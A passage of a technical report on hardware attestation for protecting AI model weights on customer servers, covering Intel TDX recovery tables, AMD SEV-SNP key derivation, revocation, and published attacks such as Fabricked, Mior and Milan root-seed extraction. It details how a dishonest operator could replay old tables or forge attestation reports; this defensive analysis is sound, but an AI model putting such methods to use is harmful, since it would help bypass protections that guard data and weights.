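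The survey therefore supports some grace period, but gives little support for twelve months. A year is nearly three times the median delay of the slowest manufacturer. However, half of that manufacturer's products took longer than the median, and data centres also need time to test and install an update. Intel applies the same twelve months however difficult the repair is. TCB-R 21 required only a new TDX module, yet the standard edition gives operators as long to install it as they had for the BIOS updates in TCB-R 20.

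### How an operator could present an old table

A developer who chooses the early edition may still get an old table. Verifiers often fetch their collateral from a local cache, and in a customer's data centre the customer may run that cache. When the developer's verifier requests TCB Info, a dishonest operator can return the standard edition instead of the early one. Intel has signed the standard edition and it has not expired, so a verifier that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept it.

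Beekman points out that this was a minor problem when the valid tables were at most six weeks apart. With a twelve-month delay, more tables are valid at the same time. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, for example, the standard edition for TDX was still at TCB-R 18, while the early edition was already at TCB-R 21. Counting the two recoveries in between, an operator could choose from four valid tables.

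Caching can extend the delay slightly. In its 2023 guidance, Intel describes how operators can gain time by downloading the old collateral the day before new collateral appears and using it until it expires, typically 30 days later. An operator who did this on 9 February 2027 could use a table without the TCB-R 21 fixes until about 11 March, thirteen months after Intel disclosed the flaws. Intel's verification library also lets a relying party accept expired collateral, so a developer who turned off the expiry check to prevent outages would remove this limit too.

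### The evaluation data number

Each table has a sequence number, called the TCB evaluation data number, that rises with every recovery. Intel keeps this number the same across all processor types and the identity files for its enclaves. A table with a higher number replaces one with a lower number.

For a long time, a verifier could see that a table had number 17 but could not tell that the table was old, because it had no signed evidence that number 18 existed. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began to publish a signed list of the numbers with the date of each recovery. Beekman writes that before the list was published, a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell the versions apart. A developer who followed Intel's announcements could already have set a minimum by hand, since Intel's library returned the number in 2023,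 but would have had to raise it after every recovery.

With the list, a verifier can check the age of a table before using it:

1. It obtains the list for TDX, which is separate from the one for SGX, and checks Intel's signature and the expiry date.
2. It works out the lowest number that the developer's policy allows.
3. It reads the number in the TCB Info and in the quoting enclave's identity file, and rejects either file if the number is too low.
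4. It looks up the server's TCB level in the usual way.

The developer can choose any grace period for the second step:

minimum number = highest number whose recovery date + grace period ≤ today

Suppose the developer gives operators 60 days to install the new module. On 1 March 2026, TCB-R 21 was 19 days old, so the minimum was still 20. On 11 April the minimum rose to 21, and operators could no longer use the standard edition to hide a missing fix. Without this rule, the developer would have had to wait until February 2027.

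Verifiers can also request a table by number from Intel's service, which returns any table from the standard edition through the early edition. It replies that lower-numbered tables are gone and that higher-numbered ones cannot be found. Scott_R_Intel explains that someone might want a table in between if a second recovery begins during the twelve months after the first. The early edition then requires the fixes from both recoveries and the standard edition requires neither, so an operator who has completed only the first needs the table between them. On 1 March 2026, a developer with the 60-day policy could have requested number 20.

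An operator who controls the verifier's network connection can also replay an old copy of the list. This would hide a new recovery only until that copy expires, which is a month after issue in Intel's example. A developer can avoid this by fetching the list directly from Intel and storing it outside the operator's control.

A verifier written before 2025 does none of this automatically. Beekman advises companies that run their own verifier to add the check, and those that use another provider's to ask whether it has done so. The number shows only which recoveries a table includes, so it does not help with flaws that Intel has disclosed but not yet added to any table, such as the August 2026 flaws in the TDX module.

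### When Intel stops servicing a processor

Intel eventually phases out fixes for older processors in two stages. It marks each stage with a notice in the TCB Info field that normally lists security advisories.

The first notice, INTEL-DOC-10000, means the processor has passed its End of Servicing Updates date. Intel no longer provides updates for it to the general market, but may offer extended servicing for a fee. A developer who sees this notice therefore needs to ask whether the operator is paying for further updates.

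The second, INTEL-DOC-10001, means the processor has passed its End of Servicing Lifetime date. Intel no longer provides updates for it or checks whether new vulnerabilities affect it. From this point, the table does not give the machine UpToDate or any other positive status.

Intel adds either notice only at the first TCB recovery after the date, and initially only to the early edition or the table with the newest number. If that recovery came six months after the end of a processor's servicing lifetime, the standard edition would take another twelve months to show the notice. A verifier with default settings could therefore keep accepting a machine for about a year and a half after Intel had stopped examining it for flaws. Once the notice takes effect, the operator cannot restore the machine's status with an update. If the hospital's server reached this stage and the developer insisted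 on a positive status, the hospital would need a newer processor to keep running the model.

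## How AMD ties signing keys to firmware versions

AMD's first technology for encrypting virtual machines, SEV, gave each processor one permanent signing key. The processor derived this Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) from a 32-byte secret in its fuses, without using the firmware version. The key therefore stayed the same after a security fix, and a copy made under the old firmware still worked.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the CEKs of three first-generation (Naples) Epyc server chips by exploiting flaws in the firmware of the chips' security processor. AMD had already fixed those flaws, but the chips would load any firmware that AMD had ever signed, so an operator could reinstall a vulnerable version and extract the key. With the key from one chip, an operator could pass off ordinary hardware as a genuine SEV machine and receive a customer's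 disk encryption key. The operator could also use it to pose as the destination for a virtual machine moving off a fully patched server.

AMD had few ways to respond. It could issue an update that changed a fuse setting so that chips would reject firmware signed with the old AMD key. The researchers looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Even if it had, customers could not have checked whether a given chip had the new setting, and the stolen keys would have stayed valid. Customers could require a minimum version of the SEV interface, but the firmware itself enforced the requirement, so modified firmware could report any version. The researchers also gave AMD the keys they had extracted from three chips so that it could revoke the keys' certificates. Revocation would have permanently disqualified those chips, since they had no other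 key, and anyone with another Naples chip could still have extracted that chip's key.

Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing the firmware versions into the key, so that each update would produce a new key. AMD's VCEK, introduced with SEV-SNP, works on this principle.

### Counting down from 255

Buhren and Seifert worked out the exact calculation with two other researchers in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), after decrypting the firmware of a Milan chip. The one-way function is SHA-384, the same hash that the chip uses for measurements. For a single component with SVN n, the chip computes a secret S(n) as follows:

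S(255) = starting secret, derived from the fuses

S(n − 1) = SHA-384( S(n) )

The chip hashes the starting secret 255 − n times, so a higher SVN means fewer hashes. Firmware with SVN 22 gets the result of 233 hashes. After a security fix raises the SVN to 23, the new firmware gets the result of 232. The new firmware can hash its secret once more to obtain the old one:

S(22) = SHA-384( S(23) )

The old firmware would have to run the last hash backwards to get from S(22) to S(23), which is not feasible.

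AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) says that the chip can compute the VCEK for any firmware version up to the current one, so that secrets can move from one version to the next. A virtual machine can request a key derived from the VCEK, and after an update it may need the earlier version of that key.

The chip puts the last secret through another one-way function to make the signing key, called the VCEK. Asad and colleagues write that an attacker cannot use the VCEK for one version to compute the VCEK for any other. This is true if the attacker has copied only the signing key, but an attacker who copies the secret behind it can keep hashing that secret and obtain the keys for older versions as well.

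### How the layers combine

The VCEK has to reflect several components at once. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe four layers on Milan. The first is the boot ROM, which AMD cannot change after manufacture. The others are the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, each with its own SVN. The chip runs one countdown after another, and each starts from the result of the last:

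A = starting secret, hashed 255 − (bootloader SVN) times

B = SHA-384( eight zero bytes, A ), hashed 255 − (SEV firmware SVN) times

C = SHA-384( eight zero bytes, B ), hashed 255 − (microcode SVN) times

VCEK = derive( SHA-384( C ) )

This is slightly simplified, because the chip runs a countdown for each of the version string's eight bytes, including four reserved bytes and one for the security processor's operating system. In the firmware that the 2021 researchers analysed, those five bytes all counted as zero.

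The zero bytes separate the layers. Without them, only the total number of hashes would matter, and a machine would have the same key with bootloader 4 and SEV firmware 23 as with bootloader 5 and SEV firmware 22. An attacker could then make up for an old version of one component with a newer version of another.

The boot ROM computes A and gives the bootloader only the starting point for the next layer, along with the value of A for the version below. The later firmware needs that second value to compute keys for older bootloaders. It also means that someone who takes over a component can sign for more combinations than the one the machine is running. Suppose an attacker takes over SEV firmware 22 on a machine with bootloader 4:

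| Bootloader version claimed | SEV firmware version claimed | Can the attacker compute the key? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | Yes |
| 4 | 23 | No |
| 5 | 22 | No |
| 3 | 23 | Yes, from the value of A for bootloader 3 |

In the last row, the forged report passes if the developer responds to the flaw by requiring SEV firmware 23 but still accepts bootloader 3. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* explains that, in general, an old secret from a lower layer can be used to derive keys with any version number in the layers above. The paper does not class this as a vulnerability, because the key still carries the insecure lower component's old version number. That reasoning holds only if the verifier checks every component and the developer keeps every minimum version up to date.

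The verifier also has to compare the components one by one. On Milan and Genoa, microcode occupies the highest byte of the 64-bit version value, so a verifier that compared two values as ordinary integers could accept an outdated bootloader because the microcode number was high. On Turin, the generation after Genoa, AMD added a fifth component and moved the SEV firmware's number to a different byte. A verifier that applied the Milan layout to a Turin report would read that number from bits that Turin leaves unused.

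### A minimum version instead of a revocation

If every relying party requires the new version, a key stolen under the old one is useless, and AMD does not need to revoke anything. Raising the minimum also works when AMD cannot remove the flaw. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in Milan's boot ROM that affected how the chip decrypted its firmware. The flaw is permanent on those chips because the boot ROM is fixed in the silicon and Milan does not prevent an operator from reinstalling an old bootloader. According to Shen and Qin, AMD stopped shipping encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's SVN. An operator can still go back to the old bootloader and take control of the security processor, but the boot ROM releases only the secret for the lowest version.

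Shen and Qin consider that repair cryptographically effective. But it works only while the starting secret stays inside the boot ROM, and their attack extracted that secret from Milan chips.

A firmware update does not by itself invalidate the old key. The 2021 paper describes stolen VCEKs as "no longer valid after a firmware upgrade", but a thief can keep signing attestation reports with the old key after the machine's owner updates the firmware. The signature is correct and the old certificate has not expired, so the relying party rejects the report only if it has set a minimum firmware version above the one the key is tied to.

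AMD supplies the numbers for this in its security bulletins. AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities*, bulletin AMD-SB-3007 of 13 February 2024, covers two flaws that Tom Dohrmann reported. The more serious one, which AMD rated medium, could let a privileged attacker read leftover data from other virtual machines. The other could make a virtual machine see the wrong time on a hardware counter. For each processor generation, the bulletin gives the firmware that contains the fixes and the lowest SEV firmware SVN that a verifier should accept:

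| Processor | Full firmware package | SEV firmware that operators can load at run time | Minimum SEV firmware SVN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | MilanPI 1.0.0.C | 1.37.10 | 0x14 (20) |
| Genoa | GenoaPI 1.0.0.B | 1.37.1E | 0x12 (18) |

The minimum SVN differs between generations. A developer who copied the Genoa value into a policy for Milan would accept Milan servers at SVN 18 or 19, which lack the fixes.

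The developer has to turn the bulletin into a policy. If the hospital runs the model on a Genoa server, the developer must add a rule to its verifier requiring the SEV firmware's SVN to be at least 18. The developer, not AMD, decides when the rule takes effect. It could have enforced the rule on the day the bulletin appeared, and some operators may already have had the fix by then, because the firmware packages are dated about two months earlier. If the developer never reads the bulletin, its verifier will keep accepting the vulnerable firmware.

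SEV-SNP also lets the owner of a virtual machine set a minimum version of the firmware's interface in a launch policy. This cannot replace the verifier's check, because the firmware on the machine enforces the policy, as it did in the original SEV, and an attacker who controls the firmware can ignore it. The attacker does not control the verifier and cannot compute a key for the firmware version the verifier requires.

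### Current, committed and reported versions

An AMD machine can run new firmware and still sign reports with the key for an older version. The security processor keeps several version records, and AMD lets the hypervisor change some of them.

The *current* version is the firmware that is running. The *committed* version is the lowest version to which the firmware will let the hypervisor roll back. The *reported* version determines which VCEK signs the attestation report. When an operator loads new SEV firmware at run time, the update is provisional at first, so the operator can roll back to the previous version if something goes wrong. Once the operator commits the update, they can no longer do so.

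Here is how the records might change during an update of the SEV firmware from 22 to 23, for a developer who requires 23:

| Step | Current | Committed | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 22 | 22 | 22 | Refused |
| Operator loads the new firmware provisionally | 23 | 22 | 22 | Refused |
| Operator commits the update | 23 | 23 | 23 | Accepted |
| Operator sets the reported version back | 23 | 23 | 22 | Refused |

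In the second row, the machine has the fix but cannot prove it, because AMD never lets provisional firmware sign with a key for a version above the committed one. Otherwise an operator could load the new firmware, pass attestation, receive the key to the weights and then return to the flawed version while the model was still running. A developer who requires a minimum reported version can therefore also be sure that the operator can no longer roll back below it at run time.

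The last row describes a feature for large fleets. After an update, a hypervisor may lower the reported version to give customers time to fetch certificates for the new key, but it cannot raise the reported version above the current one. A patched server can therefore fail the check because its operator has not finished the changeover, much as an Intel server does if its operator has not fetched a new PCK certificate.

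A fourth record, the *launch* version, shows which firmware was current when the virtual machine started on that server. It matters because an operator can usually replace the SEV firmware while virtual machines keep running. If the hospital started the model under version 22 and later updated to 23, a new report would show 23 as the reported version, even though the decrypted weights had been in memory while the firmware was still vulnerable. The launch version would still be 22. A developer who wants to rule this out can set a minimum for both versions.

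Asad and colleagues explain that the newest report format also lists which vulnerability mitigations were active at launch and which are active now. A verifier can therefore tell whether a particular mitigation is in use, as well as whether the firmware is new enough to contain it.

### AMD's Key Distribution Service

Verifiers get certificates from AMD's Key Distribution Service, a public web server. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines requests for three things: the certificates of AMD's root and intermediate keys, the revocation list, and the VCEK certificate of a particular chip at a particular version. To request a VCEK certificate, the verifier sends the product name, the chip's ID and the SVN of each component. The returned certificate contains the same ID and SVNs, which the verifier can compare with those in the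 attestation report.

AMD creates each VCEK certificate on request and doesn't store a copy. To do that for any chip at any version, AMD must be able to calculate the corresponding public key, which suggests that it keeps each chip's starting secret or something equivalent. A certificate is valid for seven years. The specification gives no sign that AMD refuses requests for versions with known flaws, and the service treats any SVN missing from a request as zero. Buhren and colleagues suggested in 2019 that AMD might stop issuing certificates for vulnerable versions. That would only partly help, because an attacker could save a certificate beforehand and use it until it expired.

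Each firmware update requires a new certificate. In *sev guest*, deeglaze recalls that, before an automated system was ready, certificates had to be installed by hand on every test machine after each host firmware upgrade. AMD wants customers to be able to prepare in advance, but its specification is inconsistent about how. According to one chapter, customers can request certificates for versions that AMD has not yet released, but according to the table that defines the request, the service returns an error if any SVN is higher than the latest. An operator who cannot get a certificate early can keep the reported version low until one is available.

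The certificates can also contain mistakes. deeglaze, who wrote most of go-sev-guest, an open-source library for checking AMD reports, found that certificates for newer Milan chips named an older revision. AMD had taken the name from the wrong part of the processor package during manufacturing. The error was still there in June 2024, and the library needed a setting to skip the revision comparison because a strict verifier would otherwise have rejected genuine machines.

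#### What the revocation list covers

AMD publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL) for each product, but the list is poorly suited to revoking a single VCEK. A standard CRL identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. Only the root certificate permits its key to sign revocation lists, and that key does not issue VCEK certificates itself. This suggests that AMD designed the list for an emergency involving the intermediate key.

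Revoking the intermediate certificate would invalidate the VCEK certificates of every chip in the product line, patched or not. Revoking Genoa's would also affect Siena, another AMD server chip that uses the same root and intermediate keys. Revocation would be a drastic response to the theft of one chip's secret, but AMD would have good reason to do it if someone stole the intermediate key, since the thief could certify any number of fake chips.

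Verifiers don't necessarily check the list anyway. In the go-sev-guest library, the relying party has to turn on the check, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. The library returns a special error when it cannot download the list, so that a verifier can easily "fail open", or continue without it. If a developer chose that behaviour and ran the verifier on the hospital's network, the hospital could disable the check by blocking the download.

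#### AMD and Intel compared

Intel and AMD both tie keys to firmware versions, but AMD leaves more of the work of judging those versions to the relying party. Intel publishes a signed status table that a verifier can apply automatically, while AMD publishes minimum version numbers in bulletins. Intel's table protects developers who do nothing, though by default a year late. AMD's version numbers don't protect those developers at all, but a developer who follows the bulletins can enforce a fix on the first day. AMD has no signed table, so an operator cannot substitute an older one. Intel can also revoke a single machine's certificate, while AMD relies on version minimums for ordinary leaks. AMD's approach is workable for a model developer with a few deployments and a security team, but riskier for a company that installs a verification library once and expects the vendor to keep it current.

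### The VLEK for cloud providers

A VCEK certificate identifies the chip that signed the report, and some cloud companies don't want customers to recognise individual machines. Since 2022 AMD has offered them an alternative, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes it as unique to a cloud provider and a firmware version. The certificate names the provider instead of the chip.

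The VLEK uses the same kind of hash countdown, but the starting secret comes from AMD's servers and not from the chip's fuses. AMD keeps a separate 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and product. A provider sets up a machine in three steps:

1. It sends AMD the machine's chip ID and firmware version.
2. AMD computes the VLEK secrets for that version from the provider's seed and encrypts them with a key that only that chip can derive.
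3. The provider loads the encrypted package into the chip, which can then sign reports with the VLEK.

After a firmware update, the provider needs secrets for the new version. A developer can reject old firmware by using the same version minimums as for the VCEK, so raising those minimums also stops a VLEK stolen under old firmware from working.

Asad and colleagues think the two keys give a verifier equivalent assurance, apart from whether the chip is identifiable. That is true while the key is secret, but a theft has wider effects with the VLEK, because all of a provider's machines with the same product and firmware version share one. If somebody extracts it from one server, the forged reports could have come from any of those machines, and a developer cannot reject the affected machine by its chip ID. AMD would have to deal with the provider's key as a whole, for which it maintains a separate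 intermediate certificate and revocation list. However, the VLEK seed is not in the silicon, so AMD could in principle give the provider a new one, whereas it cannot replace a seed in the fuses of a chip it has sold.

The machine's operator has some control over which key signs the attestation report. If the provider has loaded a VLEK, a virtual machine can normally choose between it and the chip's own key, the VCEK, but the hypervisor can restrict the machine to the VLEK at launch. The hypervisor can also block use of the VCEK. A report that would have carried a VCEK signature then contains zeros in place of the signature, and the verifier must reject it. A developer who wants to know which chip holds the weights can require a VCEK signature. This should rarely cause a dispute in the hospital's own data centre, because AMD issues VLEKs only to cloud providers that have enrolled with it.

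## Which AMD flaws an update has repaired

Since the start of 2025, researchers have published flaws that let an operator defeat SEV-SNP with software alone. AMD has repaired most of them by shipping new firmware or microcode and raising a version number, so that a developer can refuse servers without the fix. The exception is on Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, where researchers extracted the secret from which a chip derives all its signing keys. AMD has no update that replaces this secret.

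### Forged microcode

Microcode is the lowest layer of software in a processor and controls how it carries out instructions. AMD's processors should load only microcode that AMD has signed, but researchers at Google found that the signature check was faulty. Anyone with administrator access to a server could load their own microcode and so break the secrecy and integrity of a confidential virtual machine.

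AMD disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, on 3 February 2025 in bulletin AMD-SB-3019 and rated it high severity. It had already sent server makers the fix for Naples, Rome, Milan and Genoa in mid-December 2024. AMD did not add Turin to the list of affected products until 7 April 2025, and was then aiming to release the firmware for it that month.

New microcode fixed the vulnerability on every affected platform, but some platforms also needed new SEV firmware before they could attest to the fix. The operator had to install a new BIOS and restart the server. To confirm the fix, the developer checks that the SEV firmware's SVN is at least 24 on Milan or 23 on Genoa. AMD probably chose that number over the microcode's own version number because an attacker's microcode could report any version. Naples and Rome predate SEV-SNP and have no VCEK, so a developer cannot reliably check them remotely.

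Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, wrote on the oss-sec mailing list that readers could confirm the fix from inside a virtual machine by looking at these values. Bachmeyer (2025), in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, asked how the virtual machine could trust the answer if the attacker controlled both the hypervisor and the microcode. The objection is sound when a virtual machine checks its own report, because the attacker's microcode would run the check. It is much weaker when the developer's verifier runs on another computer, because the security processor that signs the report is a separate ARM core, and on a server with old SEV firmware it cannot compute the key for the new version.

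AMD warned that loading any newer microcode on a running Milan or Genoa server would cause a processor error if the server's BIOS was below a certain version. Operators who had skipped the BIOS update therefore had to install it before they could load the newer microcode for AMD's next serious flaw.

### The stack pointer flaw

A stack pointer marks where in memory a program keeps its temporary data and the addresses it will return to. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues showed that a malicious hypervisor could change the stack pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. In bulletin AMD-SB-3027, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* (15 January 2026), AMD attributes the flaw to an internal processor setting that the hypervisor should not have been able to change. The attack works when hyperthreading lets another thread share the virtual machine's processor core.

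AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6, or "medium", on a newer one. It listed a limited effect on integrity and none on confidentiality. *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement by CISPA, the German research centre where the researchers work, describes much worse results. The researchers could bypass the password prompt for administrator commands and run their own code in the virtual machine's kernel, and CISPA warns that attackers could steal keys and passwords. A developer who handled AMD's bulletins in order of severity would have reached this one late.

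The attack can make a genuine report misleading, even though it does not expose the chip's signing key. The measurement covers only what the virtual machine loaded at launch. An operator who later gets code into the kernel can request a new report containing their own public key, and that report will still carry the approved measurement. The key service would then encrypt the weights' key for the operator.

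AMD released the repaired microcode on 14 July 2025, six months before publishing its bulletin. Operators who wanted it through a BIOS update waited longer on some machines, because AMD sent server makers the firmware for Turin in June 2025, for Milan in September and for Genoa in December. As a stopgap, CISPA advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading for virtual machines with especially high integrity requirements.

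A remote party can check for this fix through the microcode's SVN, but the minimum SVN depends on the exact model. The table converts AMD's numbers to decimal. Its last column gives the SVN of the microcode that fixed the signature flaw but is still vulnerable to the stack pointer attack.

| Processor | Minimum SVN for the stack pointer fix | SVN of the earlier signature fix |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 222 | 219 |
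| Milan-X | 71 | 68 |
| Genoa | 86 | 84 |
| Genoa-X | 81 | 79 |
| Bergamo | 27 | 25 |
| Turin | 81 | 71 |
| Turin Dense | 78 | 71 |

Suppose the hospital's Genoa server has microcode 84, which lacks the fix. It would still pass if the developer had copied the minimum for Genoa-X. Applying Milan's minimum to a Milan-X server would instead reject a patched server. AMD added these minimums to the bulletin on 27 February 2026, six weeks after disclosure, although a careful reader could have worked them out from the last two digits of the microcode versions. AMD has published no minimum for developers to require on Siena.

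### False reports from genuine chips

SEV-SNP keeps a table in memory, the Reverse Map Table, that records each page's owner and permissions. The security processor fills in this table when the server starts. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) interfered with how the chip routes data between its parts, so that the security processor completed its setup without protecting the table. They could then read and write a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

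Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) describes two ways an operator could use this. The operator could make a malicious image pass as a trusted one, or could start the approved image, let it pass attestation, and then switch on debugging, which allows the hypervisor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. In the hospital, the first method would give the key for the weights to the operator's own software. The second would expose the weights even though the attestation report was true when the chip signed it.

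The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (14 April 2026) shows that AMD released the fixes to server makers between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The researchers confirmed the attack on Turin, but AMD also lists new firmware for Milan, Genoa and Siena. AMD again scored the flaw as having no effect on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads a virtual machine's memory.

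Operators had to install a new BIOS and restart because AMD offered no fix they could load at run time. The restart helps developers because the virtual machine has to attest again afterward. The SEV firmware's SVN must now be at least 29 on Milan, 28 on Genoa and Siena, and 5 on Turin. On Milan, AMD also lists a mitigation bit, a flag in the report for this fix. AMD uses a similar flag for a code-execution flaw that its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places outside the threat model.

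A minimum firmware version works here even against an attacker who can forge reports, because the attacker has not stolen a key. The chip signs the false report itself, using the key for the firmware it is running. The attacker can therefore falsify the virtual machine's details in the report, but cannot make the chip sign for a newer firmware version. Once the developer requires SVN 28, a Genoa server without the fix fails the check, whatever measurement it presents. A developer who set the Genoa minimum to 18 after AMD's February 2024 bulletin and never raised it would still accept servers vulnerable to both Fabricked and the microcode signature flaw.

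AMD had to repair this part of the design again a month later. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) presents another attack on the connections inside AMD's chips, from the same line of research, named XCA. It makes the security processor change protected settings on the operator's behalf. The researchers forged reports and enabled debugging in every attempt, on one Genoa and one Turin chip. They informed AMD on 26 September 2025 and agreed to keep the attack confidential until 12 May 2026. AMD's May bulletin (2026) lists its fixes and the values to check in an attestation report.

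AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a narrower flaw that threatens data integrity on Genoa and Turin. A malicious hypervisor with precise timing could make the security processor copy outdated data, so that a virtual machine lost its most recent changes to memory.

### Mior and Skyfall

In November 2026, researchers published two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, while fixes were still under way. An attacker can use Mior to forge attestation reports, while Skyfall only exposes data. The table compares both with the stack pointer flaw and Fabricked.

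| Attack | What the operator gains | False reports about the software? | AMD's first fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack pointer flaw | Control of code inside the virtual machine | Only by misusing a hijacked virtual machine | June–July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Reads and changes memory | Yes | November–December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Mior | Reads and changes memory | Yes | August 2026 | November 2026 |
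| Skyfall | Reads registers and some memory | No | August 2026 | November 2026 |

XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that targets the Reverse Map Table, as Fabricked does, but reaches it differently. The researchers redirected the security processor's writes to a device they controlled, so part of the real table stayed empty. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they used a graphics card. An attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. An operator running an AI model, whose server already contains GPUs, would have little trouble meeting these requirements.

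The researchers then enabled debugging on a virtual machine that had it disabled, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the chip signed reports describing the harmless image. They ran the attack on a single Turin chip. They think Milan and Genoa may be vulnerable too, but lacked the equipment to change the BIOS on those chips.

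The fix for Fabricked does not stop Mior, which does not depend on the same flaw. In the spring of 2026, a developer who followed AMD's bulletin and required SVN 5 on Turin could still have released a key to a server vulnerable to Mior, because a version minimum covers only the flaws AMD knew about when it set the number.

AMD dates its new SEV firmware for Mior to 12 August 2026, and planned to send server makers the full platform firmware in December. Mior corrupts a table while the server starts, so if an operator loads the repaired SEV firmware later, that firmware has to detect the existing corruption. Before treating a new version number as proof of a repair, a developer should ask AMD whether the August firmware does this, or wait for the platform firmware.

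*SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, describes gaps in AMD's mitigations for a group of July 2025 flaws that leak data through small timing differences. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

The researchers recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers and, in one test, a disk-encryption key. For that test they modified the virtual machine to pause while the key was in the registers. They expect a real attacker could instead step through the virtual machine until the key appeared. AMD released new microcode on 12 August 2026 and planned platform firmware for November.

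Skyfall cannot make an unpatched server look patched, so a developer can require the new microcode once AMD has tied it to an SVN. But the hospital's virtual machine receives a disk key after attestation. If the operator has already copied that key, neither the update nor a new key will protect the data on the old encrypted disk, because the operator can keep a copy of that disk too.

### The Milan root seed

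Shen and Qin used an old flaw in Milan's boot ROM to run their own code on the security processor. They then exploited weak protection of the chip's fuses to extract the starting secret, which they call the root seed. They worked on an EPYC 7413 and did not have to open the machine. Their code is public.

With the seed, an attacker can compute that chip's signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. A report showing the Milan fixes described above is therefore much weaker evidence that they are installed. An operator with the seed could leave a Milan server vulnerable to Fabricked and still produce a validly signed report that lists SEV firmware 29 and has the mitigation bit set.

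Researchers had already recovered such seeds in 2021, but with a physical attack, which AMD's threat model excludes. Shen and Qin needed only control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which the threat model covers.

#### AMD's reply

Shen and Qin reported their work in two parts. MilanLaunchy is the exploit for the boot ROM flaw, and BadFuse is the extraction of the seed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
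| 6 January | Shen and Qin report MilanLaunchy to AMD |
| 20 January | AMD sets 24 February as the publication date |
| 30 January | AMD asks for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affects its Threadripper PRO workstation chips |
| 8 April | Shen and Qin report BadFuse |
| 29 April | AMD replies about BadFuse |
| 12 May | AMD publishes a security brief about MilanLaunchy |

In its reply of 29 April, which Shen and Qin print in an appendix, AMD said that an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". The reason given was that BadFuse works only after MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) makes a similar argument, calling MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and stating that it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The document does not mention the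 extracted seed.

As AMD says, the attack needs the old flaw, which current firmware does not have. Running current firmware protects an honest operator from outsiders, as long as nobody can replace it, but does not protect a developer from the operator. An operator can reinstall the vulnerable bootloader, extract the seed, and return to current firmware. AMD's answer relies on its 2021 repair, which only stopped the old bootloader from signing for newer versions. The second attack removes that limit, because an operator with the seed can sign for newer versions too.

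#### Whether anything would restore trust

New firmware cannot repair a chip whose seed has been copied, because every new key would still come from the same seed. Shen and Qin suggest design changes, such as protecting the fuses that hold the seed against later modification, or deriving the signing key from the contents of the firmware as well as its version number. With the second change, AMD could no longer ship several firmware releases under one SVN, and new firmware could no longer attest as an older version. These changes could help future chips, but they would not make a copied seed secret again.

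Revoking chips one at a time would work only for known key thefts. AMD's revocation list is poorly suited to single chips, so in practice each developer would have to block the chip's ID. Finding out which chips to block is harder, because forged reports look the same as those from the real chip. The owner of a second-hand server cannot easily know what a previous owner did with it.

In at least some settings, a list of approved chip IDs is more useful than a list of blocked ones. A developer that rents Milan servers from a company it trusts can accept only those machines and so reject a forgery that uses the seed of a chip bought elsewhere. In the hospital case, however, the approved chip belongs to the party the developer is guarding against.

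Using the VLEK, the cloud providers' shared key, probably does not avoid the problem either. Shen and Qin point out that AMD delivers it to each machine through a channel that the VCEK protects. Someone with a Milan chip's seed might therefore also be able to unwrap the provider's key and sign reports that do not identify any chip.

The remaining option is to retire the whole Milan generation, which AMD could do by revoking its intermediate certificate. Reissuing certificates to honest operators would not work, because the new certificates would depend on the same seeds. Many companies would therefore lose confidential computing on servers they have never tampered with, which may be one reason AMD has preferred to call the problem solved.

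A developer can stop trusting Milan chips without waiting for AMD. Each generation has its own intermediate certificate, so a verifier can reject every report that depends on Milan's, and a thief with a Milan seed cannot use it to impersonate a Genoa or Turin chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated the extraction only on Milan. A developer who ships weights to customers' own buildings has good reason to reject Milan reports now, even though a hospital with a Milan server would have to buy a newer one.

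## How Nvidia revokes GPU certificates and firmware

Even if the hospital's Intel or AMD processor passes every check, the developer still has to check the GPU that will hold the weights. For each release of its driver and firmware, Nvidia publishes a reference integrity manifest (RIM), a signed file of the measurements that the release should produce. It also runs an online service that verifiers can use to check whether the certificate behind a GPU or a manifest is still good. To disqualify a GPU or a manifest, Nvidia changes the status that the service returns for its certificate.

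### From the fused key to the report

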